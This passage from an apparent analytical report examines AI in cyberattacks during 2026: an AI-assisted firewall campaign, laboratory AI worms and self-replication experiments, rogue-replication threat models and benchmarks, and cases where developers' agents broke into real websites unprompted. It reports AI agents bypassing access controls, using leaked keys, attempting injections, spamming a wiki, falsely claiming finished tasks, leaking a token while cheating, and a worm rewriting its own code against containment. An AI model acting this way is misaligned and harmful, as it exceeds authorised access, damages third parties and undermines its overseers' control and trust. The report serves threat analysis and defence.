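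A person directed the campaign, and AI acted as an agent in at most part of it. For most of the operation, a model wrote a program that then ran, or a plan that the person followed. But according to CyberInsider, a settings file on the server allowed an AI coding tool to run certain attack programs without asking for approval each time. In those cases the model could choose its next action based on what it saw, as an agent does. The file doesn't show how often the tool acted alone or whether it succeeded.

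AI gave the attacker little help when an attempt failed, although this is where an agent should differ most from a script. When a network was hard to attack, the attacker moved on to an easier one, as a scripted tool would have done. AWS thinks this suggests that the attacker's advantage came from efficiency and scale, and that AI added little technical skill.

That reading is plausible, but there are other explanations. An old exploit won't work on a patched machine however skilled the attacker is, so some of these failures reflect the victims' patching more than the attacker's ability. Moving on can also be sensible for an attacker with hundreds of other networks to try, as Herley's economics would predict. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on CVE-Bench that month shows that the models of the time could do more than this attacker got out of them, although every application in that test was vulnerable.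 An amateur who runs into safety filters, or doesn't know what to ask for, may get much less from a model than its test scores suggest.

### Breadth and depth of compromise

AWS rated this campaign as broad but shallow. The breadth of a compromise is the number of machines or organisations the attacker gains any access to, and its depth is how much the attacker can control in each one. An attacker who can log in to a firewall but get no further has a shallow compromise, while one who controls every account in the organisation and can delete its backups has a deep one.

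Even the campaign's breadth is uncertain. Some organisations owned several of the 600 firewalls, so there were fewer than 600 victims. But the attacker's logs list 2,516 targets in 106 countries. CyberInsider writes that the attacker started from a firewall's settings when processing each target, which would imply that the attacker had stolen settings from far more than 600 devices. Williams describes the logged targets as potential, which is easier to reconcile with Amazon's count.

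Although the campaign was shallow on average, in several organisations the attacker took over Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages a company's user accounts, and copied the entire credential database. The attacker also went after backup servers, which ransomware gangs often disable first so that victims can't restore their files. AWS regards this as possible preparation for ransomware but doesn't report that the attacker encrypted anything. The known harm is therefore unauthorised access, stolen credentials and the cost of cleaning up. Nobody seems to have estimated the financial cost of this harm, and the stolen passwords remain useful to criminals until their owners change them.

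A harm estimate for this kind of campaign needs a separate term for the few deep compromises:

harm = n × (c + pL)

- *n* is the number of organisations the attacker enters.
- *c* is what each of them spends on checking its network and changing passwords.
- *p* is the share of them in which the attacker gets deep enough to use ransomware.
- *L* is the average loss where that happens.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the attacker enters 500 organisations, each spends $5,000 on the clean-up, and 1% suffer a ransomware attack costing $1 million. The total cost is 500 × ($5,000 + $10,000) = $7.5 million, and two-thirds of it falls on five organisations. If the attacker is stopped before using ransomware, the total is $2.5 million.

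The formula also shows why an attacker who gives up easily can still do serious damage. If one network in a hundred has almost no internal defences, an attacker who tries 500 networks will find about five of them without special skill. AI can increase the number of deep compromises just by letting an attacker try more networks, which raises *n*. It could also raise *p* by overcoming obstacles inside a network, but Amazon's evidence for that is much weaker.

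### What a password-guessing script could have done

A script could almost certainly have broken into the 600 firewalls. Fixed programs routinely try lists of common passwords on every exposed login page, and Mirai had infected tens of thousands of devices that way within a day. Company firewalls are presumably better protected than home cameras, but the attacker broke into only 15 a day.

A closer comparison is another exposed server that researchers found in June 2026, which held working logins for Fortinet devices in 194 countries. SecurityWeek's *FortiBleed* (2026) reports more than 86,000 affected devices, which the security researcher Kevin Beaumont estimated at about half of all Fortinet firewalls facing the internet. The attackers had tested the logins with automated scripts, making roughly 1.16 billion attempts on 320,000 targets, or about 3,600 per target. Consulting a language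 model for every attempt, at even a hundredth of a cent each, would have cost $116,000 with no obvious benefit.

SOCRadar's *FortiBleed* (2026) dates that campaign to February or earlier. If it began in February, the attackers collected about 600 working logins a day on average, as many as the earlier attacker collected in 39 days.

| | Campaign of January and February 2026 | FortiBleed |
|---|---|---|
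| Devices | over 600 | about 86,600 |
| Countries | over 55 | 194 |
| Source of passwords | common and reused passwords | earlier leaks, guessing and cracking |
| Confirmed deep compromises | "multiple" organisations | 148 organisations |
| Use of AI | planning, code and some commands | research and writing of tools |

FortiBleed is an imperfect example of an attack without AI. SOCRadar later attributed it to a ransomware group and found that someone working with the group had built a research system of 14 AI agents and used AI to write login-testing programs, though the programs themselves did the testing. The group was also more capable than the earlier attacker and started with a large collection of stolen passwords. The comparison can't show how much AI contributed to either campaign, but it shows that 600 firewalls is a small number for an attack on this weakness.

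Many of the FortiBleed passwords seem to have come from earlier break-ins. Fortinet blamed guessed passwords and credentials from previous incidents, including some that involved three known vulnerabilities (The Hacker News, 2026). Patching a flaw doesn't change the passwords that attackers have already stolen through it. Some of the harm from a known vulnerability can therefore come long after a machine has been patched, and a model that counts only unpatched machines will leave it out.

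The gap between breadth and depth was even larger in FortiBleed. Early reports put the number of affected domains at about 21,000. CloudSEK's *Inside the FortiBleed Open Directory* (2026) traced the figure of 21,632 through the attackers' files and found only 918 organisations (4.2%) where the attackers had captured traffic from inside the network, and 148 (0.7%) with confirmed compromises. These percentages are rough, because CloudSEK gives two different explanations of what the 21,632 entries were, neither of which makes them a list of breached companies. CloudSEK also found devices from other manufacturers in the data, so the total for Fortinet firewalls is probably too high. Even so, treating every entry as a full compromise would overstate the number of confirmed compromises by a factor of more than a hundred.

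### How much of the harm was uplift

Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said that AI had let the attacker work on a scale that once required "substantial resources and technical expertise", according to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* (2026). Nick Harris, a security chief whom Williams interviewed, was less impressed by the attack, calling it "standard automation via custom tooling", but he worried that AI was lowering the skill required. The two views are compatible, because a script could have done most of the work and AI could have helped the attacker write it.

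Simple programs have always been able to guess passwords by changing one digit at a time, so the analyst Rik Turner, another of Williams's interviewees, goes too far in suggesting that AI greatly speeds this up.

Nobody observed what the same attacker would have done without AI, so the uplift can only be guessed at. The uplift in breadth could range from zero, if the attacker could have compromised the same 600 firewalls with a ready-made password guesser, to all 600, if the attacker would otherwise have given up. Amazon's evidence doesn't rule out either extreme, but Amazon describes someone who could already run standard tools and automate routine tasks, which suggests that the attacker would have compromised a good number of the firewalls anyway.

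AI probably made more difference after the first login. One person working by hand would struggle to sort through hundreds of firewalls' settings, map the networks behind them and decide which to pursue in five weeks. A competent programmer could have automated much of this work without AI, but this attacker apparently was not one. AI therefore most likely helped the attacker follow up far more of the break-ins, and so find more of the few networks that were easy to compromise deeply. The files don't include a count of these networks, so we can't use them to test this idea.

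Both analyses also rely on files that the attacker carelessly left exposed, and an attacker who used AI more skilfully might also have secured the server. There is no comparable record of a similar amateur attacking the same firewalls without AI. Amazon's comparison with a "larger and more skilled team" is an expert's estimate of what the work used to require. It may be a good one, but nobody measured such a team.

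AI companies can see more than Amazon could because they have attackers' conversations with the AI as well as the results. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) tries to judge uplift in speed, scale and depth separately, which suits this campaign because the uplift probably differed for each. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the report, published in September, describes single operators who completed break-ins within two or three hours and handled dozens of victims at once. Anthropic said such work would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier. This is again a comparison with a hypothetical team, but the speed of the break-ins suggests that the shallow results of January and February may already understate what a lone attacker can do.

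## Laboratory worms driven by AI models, May and June 2026

The FortiGate attacker had to direct the campaign personally and relied on AI companies that could have closed the attacker's accounts. In May and June 2026, two research groups reported experiments with software that needed neither an operator nor an AI company once it was running. Both groups attacked only machines they had set up themselves. Their results are the first real measurements of how an AI worm might spread, although the targets were easy ones.

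### Fifteen weeks on a vulnerable network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that ran on an open-weight model. The team came mostly from the University of Toronto, with members from Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. They built an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices, and gave each machine at least one weakness. The weaknesses were known vulnerabilities (such as the one WannaCry and NotPetya used), default passwords and misconfigurations. The model dated from 2025 and was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, though an expensive one made for data centres.

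The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4.

The worm exploited 23.1 of the 33 machines, or 70% of the network. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8%, which Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) rounded to "nearly three-quarters". That figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm went on to exploit. Their figure for copies, 61.8% of the network, is based on all 33 machines.

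The worm's attempts to gain control of a machine succeeded 44% of the time. In two-thirds of the failures, it had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable technique but wrote faulty code. It made up for this by trying again. If every attempt on every machine had the same 44% chance, three attempts per machine would be enough to take 82% of the network. The worm took only 70% in a week, so some machines must have been much harder to take than others.

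Three other machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm received published information about these flaws while it was running, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). Its success ranged from 13 of 27 attempts for a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool, to 15 of 17 for one of two flaws in Linux. For the Linux flaws, the information included exploit instructions that other people had already published. Rohlf thought GPT-4 had used similar material in the Illinois experiment. The result shows that a small model can apply a new public exploit, but not that it can develop one.

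Guan and colleagues write that such a worm could start using a flaw within hours of disclosure. That would depend on somebody publishing usable instructions that quickly, and for React2Shell this took about 30 hours. The two Linux flaws help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine.

### How fast the worm spread

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer reached 90% of its targets across the internet within ten minutes. The model had to answer hundreds of requests for each machine it attacked. If the number of copies had grown exponentially, it would have doubled about every 30 hours. The hypothetical AI worm with a thousandth of Slammer's attempts and ten times its targets would have doubled every 14 minutes, so those assumptions greatly overestimated how fast such a worm would spread.

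The worm's growth may not have been exponential. Guan and colleagues describe it as linear at first, then slowing as the worm ran out of machines that were easy to infect. The difference hardly matters on 33 machines but would be enormous on a large network. The worm would reach 75,000 machines, Slammer's total, in about 20 days if it doubled every 30 hours, but would need more than 60 years at a steady three machines a day. A network this small can't show which projection is closer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an outbreak would develop on the internet.

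### Attacks fitted to each target

The Toronto worm, unlike a scripted worm, examined each machine before choosing an attack, so patching one flaw might still leave a machine open to attack through others.

The best evidence that this matters is the worm's success against weaknesses that no public exploit fits. Averaged over machines, it succeeded in 55% of its attempts on misconfigurations and similar weaknesses, and in 52% of those on known vulnerabilities. A script can include a published exploit, but a misconfiguration may look different on every network.

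A script with the public exploits for the planted flaws and a list of common passwords would also have compromised some of the 33 machines, probably in minutes. The paper's main results don't include such a script for comparison, so nobody knows how many more machines the worm compromised because it used AI.

Guan and colleagues rightly argue that turning a collection of exploits into a reliable worm takes a great deal of engineering, but their own worm also required a great deal. They attribute its success more to the software they built around the model than to the model itself, which suggests that a low-skilled attacker who downloaded the same model would get much less out of it.

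### What stolen computing power changes

When a worm runs its model on machines it has captured, their owners pay for the computing time that each tailored attack needs. Each additional victim then costs the attacker nothing.

If that is right, Herley's distinction between scalable and targeted attacks begins to break down. A careful attack on a machine worth ten cents would no longer lose money, and attackers would have more reason to attack neglected software. In an accompanying FAQ, Guan and colleagues conclude that every connected machine becomes a potential target, if only as a base for attacking the next one.

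A criminal who stole a suitable graphics processor instead of renting one at $1 to $2 an hour would save roughly $168 to $336 a week. The rent would come to about $8 to $16 for each of the 20.4 machines in an average run, and a real worm might need more than one processor. Herley put the price of a compromised computer at 10 to 18 cents, so a criminal who rented the processor would lose nearly all the rent at these prices.

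Stolen computing power still has an opportunity cost, though. A criminal who controls a processor worth $1 an hour could mine cryptocurrency on it or sell access to it, and gives up that income by using it to break into cameras worth pennies. The worm makes economic sense only if it finds victims worth more than the lost income or captures more processors. Code Red and Slammer also spread at zero marginal cost, but fitting attacks to each machine at that cost would be new.

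The evidence that the worm can run entirely on stolen computing power is weaker than the evidence that it can spread. Guan and colleagues had only 30 graphics processors for all their experiments, so a shared pool of them ran the model throughout the 15 main runs. None of these week-long runs tested a worm that relied only on stolen computing power. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured machine with a suitable processor in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). The researchers acknowledge that the worm might have spread more slowly if it had started from a single processor.

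### No provider to cut off access

Guan and colleagues point out that even perfect safeguards at AI companies would not stop a worm that carries its own copy of an open-weight model. The model they used is freely available, so no one can restrict how people use it (The Star, *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI*, 2026).

Investigators would also have to rely solely on what they found on the infected machines, because no company would hold records of the worm's exchanges with its model.

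### Palisade's replication study

A month before the Toronto paper, the security research lab Palisade Research published a narrower experiment. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could break into a server and leave a working copy of an AI model there, with the software needed to run it. They built the targets for the experiment, each a simple web application with one easy flaw, no defences, and login details for the server stored where an intruder could find them. They gave the agent the target's address and told it to break in and replicate. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered requests.

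The table gives the results for the first target. The success rate leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
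| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals is reasonable for the open-weight models, because an attacker can train them not to refuse, but it overstates the success rates of the commercial models. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% of its runs when refusals are counted.

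Only the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own model files, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install a weaker model.

Better hacking also explains less of the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months than it seems to. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. It failed at moving the files and getting the software to run, which is ordinary system administration. Opus 4.6 broke in about as often but was much better at those later steps.

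Air and colleagues also showed that a copy could continue the attack. Starting from a machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. This shows that such a chain is possible, but with a 33% chance at each step, three steps in a row would succeed only about once in 27 tries. A real worm could tolerate many failures because each copy can try again.

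### The simulated upper bound of 13,000 copies

Palisade also built a public simulator that projects how far such agents could spread. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours. The simulator uses the success rates and times measured in the laboratory and assumes that the agents never run out of targets. Palisade's researchers call the result an upper limit rather than a realistic forecast.

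A simple formula gives almost the same number. If every copy makes one attempt per round and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of copies after *n* rounds is

copies = (1 + p)^n

Air and colleagues found that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. At 45 minutes per replication, twelve hours allows 16 rounds, and an 81% success rate then gives about 13,000 copies (1.81^16). The table shows how this number changes when only the success rate varies.

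| Success rate per attempt | Expected copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| 81% (Opus 4.6) | 13,000 |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 96 |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B) | 16 |
| 8.1% (Opus 4.6, if one machine in ten is suitable) | 3 or 4 |

The headline figure therefore depends almost entirely on a success rate measured on servers with planted flaws. It also seems to assume that every copy is as capable as Opus. In the experiment, Opus left behind a Qwen model with a success rate of 19%, so later generations would have spread much more slowly unless somebody had first stolen Opus's files.

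### Objections to the experiments, and the replies

Neither laboratory had defenders. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026), Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, described the Toronto study as a proof of concept in a "target-rich test environment". He thought that even basic monitoring could detect some of the worm's scanning and repeated attempts. Guan and colleagues largely accept this, writing that they measured how well the worm exploits individual weaknesses and did not test whether it could find rare targets in a well-kept network or survive once defenders were looking for it. They also deliberately gave the worm no ability to hide, and warn that a criminal might add one.

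The planted flaws matter at least as much. Because all 33 machines had a weakness, the worm never wasted effort on one it couldn't enter. In a network where one machine in ten was vulnerable, it would have spent most of its time on the other nine, and sometimes it would have identified nonexistent flaws, as it did in the experiment. Making hundreds of model requests to attack a patched machine uses a lot of time and computing power, even when someone else owns the processor, whereas a scripted tool gives up in a fraction of a second.

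Some experts stressed that the models had acted on explicit instructions. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins compared Palisade's experiment to automated intrusion, not "machine life". This is a fair correction to some headlines, but it matters little when modelling threats from criminals, who would give the same instructions. Palisade did not test whether agents might replicate for their own ends.

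Watkins also pointed to the size of the files. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, so copying it takes at least 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and should be easy to notice on a monitored network. Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI routinely move such files, and that each replication takes under an hour while organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. That median covers all kinds of intrusion, many of them much harder to notice than such a large transfer, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

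The hardest objection to answer in mid-2026 was that suitable hardware was scarce. Palisade's agents could replicate only to servers with powerful graphics processors, and Air and colleagues themselves thought the main bottleneck would probably be finding servers that were both suitable and exploitable. The Toronto worm could spread to machines that couldn't run a model, but it still needed some that could. Both groups expected the obstacle to shrink as models got smaller and ordinary devices became more powerful.

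Some evidence for this came in October, when Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study, estimated that small models may be months away from replicating on cheap connected devices such as television boxes. One small model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, could complete the whole process, and Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps.

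Such a worm would spread slowly, taking days to double the number of infected devices. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports that the researchers based their estimate on Kimwolf, a botnet that had infected more than two million devices at its peak, and called the estimate rough because it rests on one botnet and one type of gadget. With a doubling time of three days, a worm would need about nine weeks to go from one device to two million. Kimwolf also shows that criminals could already reach these devices in large numbers. An AI worm's main advantages over such a botnet would be that it could adapt to unfamiliar devices and would have no central server for defenders to shut down.

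### Defences that still work

Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, told reporters, "You have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this". But Guan and colleagues write in the team's paper that even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm. Segmentation divides a network so that each machine can reach only a few others. In the test network, every machine could reach every other, which they call the worst case. They also recommend removing unneeded software and using zero-trust systems, which check every request for access instead of trusting machines that are already inside.

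Patching still works too, although Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology told Live Science that "you can't patch your way out of it". One patch would not stop a worm that can exploit other flaws, but each patch removes a route, and a machine with no known weaknesses left is safe from a worm that uses only those. In U of T Engineering's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, Papernot gives the public the usual advice to install updates, use strong passwords and turn on multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. Cleaning a machine without fixing its weakness would achieve little, since surviving copies of the worm could reinfect it, as happened with Code Red.

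The slow spread also gives defenders time to notice and isolate a worm that needs five days to take half of a small, undefended network. Guan and colleagues expect this window to shrink as models and hardware improve.

### How the researchers handled publication

The Toronto team withheld the worm's code, the name of the model and the details of how the system works. Before publication they consulted several university offices, disclosed the threat to Canadian government bodies and asked for advice on how to publish without helping attackers. They are working with the university on a process for giving vetted researchers access to the code for defensive work, and they plan to release the test network publicly.

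The researchers also had to keep the worm from escaping. Several times, it changed its own code after a failed attempt, so they couldn't rely on any safeguard that ran on a machine it might control. They enforced the isolation from outside those machines, and recommend that other experts review such containment plans separately from the research.

Palisade, by contrast, published its code, its instructions to the agents and records of the runs, so other researchers can check the 81% but can't yet reproduce the Toronto results. Publishing this material was probably less risky for Palisade because its agents attacked only simple applications written for the experiment. Guan and colleagues justified publishing at all by arguing that criminals and states are probably doing similar work already. A security expert who commented on Palisade's study in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* knew of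 nobody who had yet used a self-copying model of this kind in a real attack.

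## AI agents that attack without being told to

Researchers had instructed the laboratory worms to attack, but during 2026 several AI developers found that their own agents had tried to break into real systems without being told to, in some cases while looking up public statistics. Most of these attempts did little known damage, but they don't fit a threat model that starts with a human attacker's goals.

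### How the model changes when nobody intends the attack

In Herley's account, criminals leave most machines alone because attacking them would cost more than it earned. That doesn't protect anyone from an agent whose task is to find a figure on a government website, because the agent may try to break in even if the site holds nothing a thief could sell. The likely targets are therefore sites with information that agents are asked to find, and the number of attacks depends on how many tasks people give agents rather than how many criminals there are.

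A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

successful attacks = runs × share that meet an obstacle × share of those that turn to an attack × share of attacks that succeed

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer runs a million tasks and 5% of them meet an obstacle. The agent resorts to an attack in 1% of those cases, and 10% of the attacks succeed. That makes 500 attacks and 50 intrusions, even though 99.95% of the tasks involved no attack.

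Site owners mainly affect the last factor, through patching and other ordinary precautions, and the developer can reduce the others. The prospect of prison does not deter an agent, but the developer can stop it and read the records of what it did, which is rarely possible with a criminal.

Software caused unintended harm long before AI agents existed. The Morris worm of November 1988 infected thousands of computers within a day, about a tenth of those then on the internet, though its author apparently hadn't meant to disrupt them. But the worm was a scripted tool. A scripted data collector may overload a website by retrying too often, but it won't start looking for security flaws unless someone programmed it to. Almost none of the hacking attempts by agents on ordinary tasks, even the crude ones, would have happened if a script had been doing the work.

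### METR's rogue replication model

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, worked through a much more serious version of the problem in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024). The danger there is a growing population of agents that no person controls. The sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable model spreads beyond its developer's control, because the developer releases its files or someone steals them.
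2. Some agents that run on the model go rogue, meaning that nobody controls them any longer.
3. The agents earn money, for instance by fraud, and use it to obtain computing power for more copies.
4. They spread over many small, hidden groups of computers, which authorities struggle to find and shut down.
5. The population becomes large enough to do serious harm.

METR found no decisive barrier to this. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. METR estimated that agents with 5% of the market in this fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. To get computing power, the agents could try to use shell companies to get past suppliers' identity checks, or they could buy gaming graphics cards. METR estimated that the combined power of these cards equals that of about 10 million H100s, which are processors used in data centres. At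 $2 an hour each, $200 million would pay for about 11,400 H100s to run for a year.

The 5% is the weak point because it is an assumption about success, not a forecast. Criminals already compete for that money, can use the same models, and have accomplices with bank accounts. Herley observed that moving stolen money is harder than stealing it, and this applies even more to an AI agent that can't open an account in its own name.

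METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority. The argument is that if a model can run a large fraud business by itself and its weights are freely available, human criminals will also be using it for fraud, with more money and fewer obstacles than rogue agents. Rogue agents would then add to an existing problem, and a developer worried about fraud would do better to focus on what the model can do regardless of who controls it.

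*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that a population of rogue agents would become harder to remove over time without anyone planning it, because copies that evade detection or earn money more efficiently would displace the others. This requires copies to differ in ways that they pass on. Copies of one model's files are identical, so at first the agents could differ only in their instructions, notes and software. That would probably make such evolution slow unless the agents could also retrain the model.

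### RepliBench and highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

METR's sequence can be broken into skills that researchers can test separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, measures four:

- obtaining the model's weights, the files that contain everything it has learned
- replicating onto other computers
- obtaining money or computing power
- persistence, which means keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control

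The institute tested seven leading models in a sealed environment on 20 groups of tasks. The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the groups, and on nine in their hardest versions. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about half the time. That success rate may be enough for an agent that can retry undetected, but an agent whose first failure sets off an alarm needs a higher one.

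The models were good at renting computers through suppliers' websites and at handling cryptocurrency. They never got past an identity check, and they struggled to copy weights out from behind realistic defences or to set up a lasting installation of themselves. Some claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, or refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, so low scores didn't always mean low ability.

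RepliBench is better evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that fails an essential part of replication probably can't replicate by itself, but the UK AI Security Institute does not infer that a model that passes every part could complete the whole process. The results are also old. By May 2026, agents in Palisade's laboratory were copying models onto vulnerable servers, although people had told them to and had prepared the servers.

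In March 2026 researchers described a more capable attacker, called a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, that would plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. They listed five things it would have to do: maintain its own infrastructure, coordinate its copies, acquire computing power and money, evade detection and shutdown, and improve its own abilities. A state or criminal group could do some of this work for its agent, but an agent that had escaped control would have to do all of it alone, while sticking to its own aims and resisting people who wanted to stop it. The researchers therefore thought early agents of this kind were unlikely to escape control.

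They guessed that such agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030, assuming that the length of the tasks AI can complete would keep doubling every seven or eight months. Air and colleagues cite a newer METR doubling time of roughly four months, which would move the range up to about 2027 to 2028 if it also held for hacking. Neither rate is much evidence of whether an agent would have any lasting aim to replicate, and Air's team think current systems may not.

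### What OpenAI told more than 100 organisations

By 26 September 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about what its agents had done during training and testing. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the company sends a notice when a model bypassed security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of a service, or when OpenAI can't tell whether data was meant to be public. A notice therefore doesn't establish that an agent reached private information or compromised anything.

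OpenAI sorts the cases into five categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Access control bypass | Getting around a restriction on who may use a site or how |
| Exposed credentials | Using passwords or keys that someone left in public view |
| Query or command injection | Sending input that a site may wrongly treat as an instruction |
| Access to runtime internals | Reaching the inner workings of software while it runs |
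| Agent spam | Posting on other people's websites |

Fortune (2026) reports an example of the second category. Agents used keys to get past limits on automated access to an FBI database of public crime figures. One of those keys was on an obscure page of the code-sharing site GitHub. The agents also made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks.

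The most severe case OpenAI has identified is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

The best-documented government case is in Australia. In June an agent researching public spending on medicines got past restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that the portal contained private information but that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to that portal, and only public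 information was involved at the other Australian sites. OpenAI found the activity during a review in mid-August, but the agencies didn't hear of it until September. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

### Agents that probed websites during ordinary tasks

Outside researchers, led by the research lab Transluce and the security company Corridor, found more cases in the records of public web services. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts in May and June to hack providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers link the last two to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. In each case the agents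 were collecting data and turned to an attack after ordinary requests failed.

A week later the researchers reported two similar attempts. On 17 June agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one crude attempt to get around its filters. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) matched the requests to a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states, from a public Google test of web research. The other target was Library and Archives Canada, where 13 of 899 recorded requests were attacks. The agents seem to have been looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The researchers do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI.

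All five attempts appear to have failed. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that officials in both countries found no sign of compromise. But the public records are incomplete, and Cable and colleagues can't rule out successful attacks that don't appear in them.

Jack Cable, co-founder of Corridor, told Axios that the methods were "quite limited, quite rudimentary" and that defenders have known about these classes of weakness for decades (Sabin, 2026, *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*). A flaw can belong to a known class without being a known vulnerability in the strict sense. An injection flaw in one agency's own website, for example, has no CVE number and may have gone unnoticed, so a list of published flaws would not warn the owner. A standard scanning tool could have sent the same attacks,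 but only if somebody had chosen to point it at a library.

It is less clear why the agents did this. The activity in the first report dates back to at least 6 March, with weaker signs from November 2025, and became more aggressive by May and June. Cable and colleagues think this timing is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, but it doesn't prove that they did. If training rewards an agent for the right answer regardless of how it got there, the agent earns the same reward for breaking into a system to get the answer as for finding it through a search.

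### Similar cases at other developers

Anthropic and Meta have had incidents similar to OpenAI's. Calcalist reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. According to The Decoder, this happened during evaluations run by outside groups, and Meta found that one of its models had exploited flaws in a connected service.

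The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident from 25 to 28 July. AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, according to the institute's findings quoted in Willison (2026). The agents' attempts to target real people and organisations failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. Scientific American reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions.

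These agents were told to hack something, though not the targets they chose, and the institute had switched off the models' safety filters. Isolating the agents better from the internet would prevent most such mistakes. The search for Canadian divorce records is more worrying for people who use agents in ordinary work, because those agents often need the internet and nobody would think to contain them like hacking tools.

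Agents can also do harm without attacking anything. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline, each alongside a matched version that lacked only the supposed cause. The reported harm recurred in 89% of 108 replications. Most of the incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker, and the agent had done its task but overlooked an ordinary hazard. Agents running on five current models repeated the original error between 18% and 33% of the time. Those rates come from situations already known to have caused an accident, so they are weak evidence of the risk in a typical run. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models, and would be a simple precaution if it also worked outside the experiment.

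### Known harm and open investigations

In most of the reported cases, the known harm is unauthorised access, extra traffic, unwanted posts and the cost of investigating. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records with some 7,000 processors, at more than $500,000 a day. A month of searching costs at least $15 million, which may well exceed the direct damage from the smaller incidents, though nobody seems to have estimated that damage. According to TechSpot, one model also posted a researcher's access token publicly while trying to cheat on a mathematical task.

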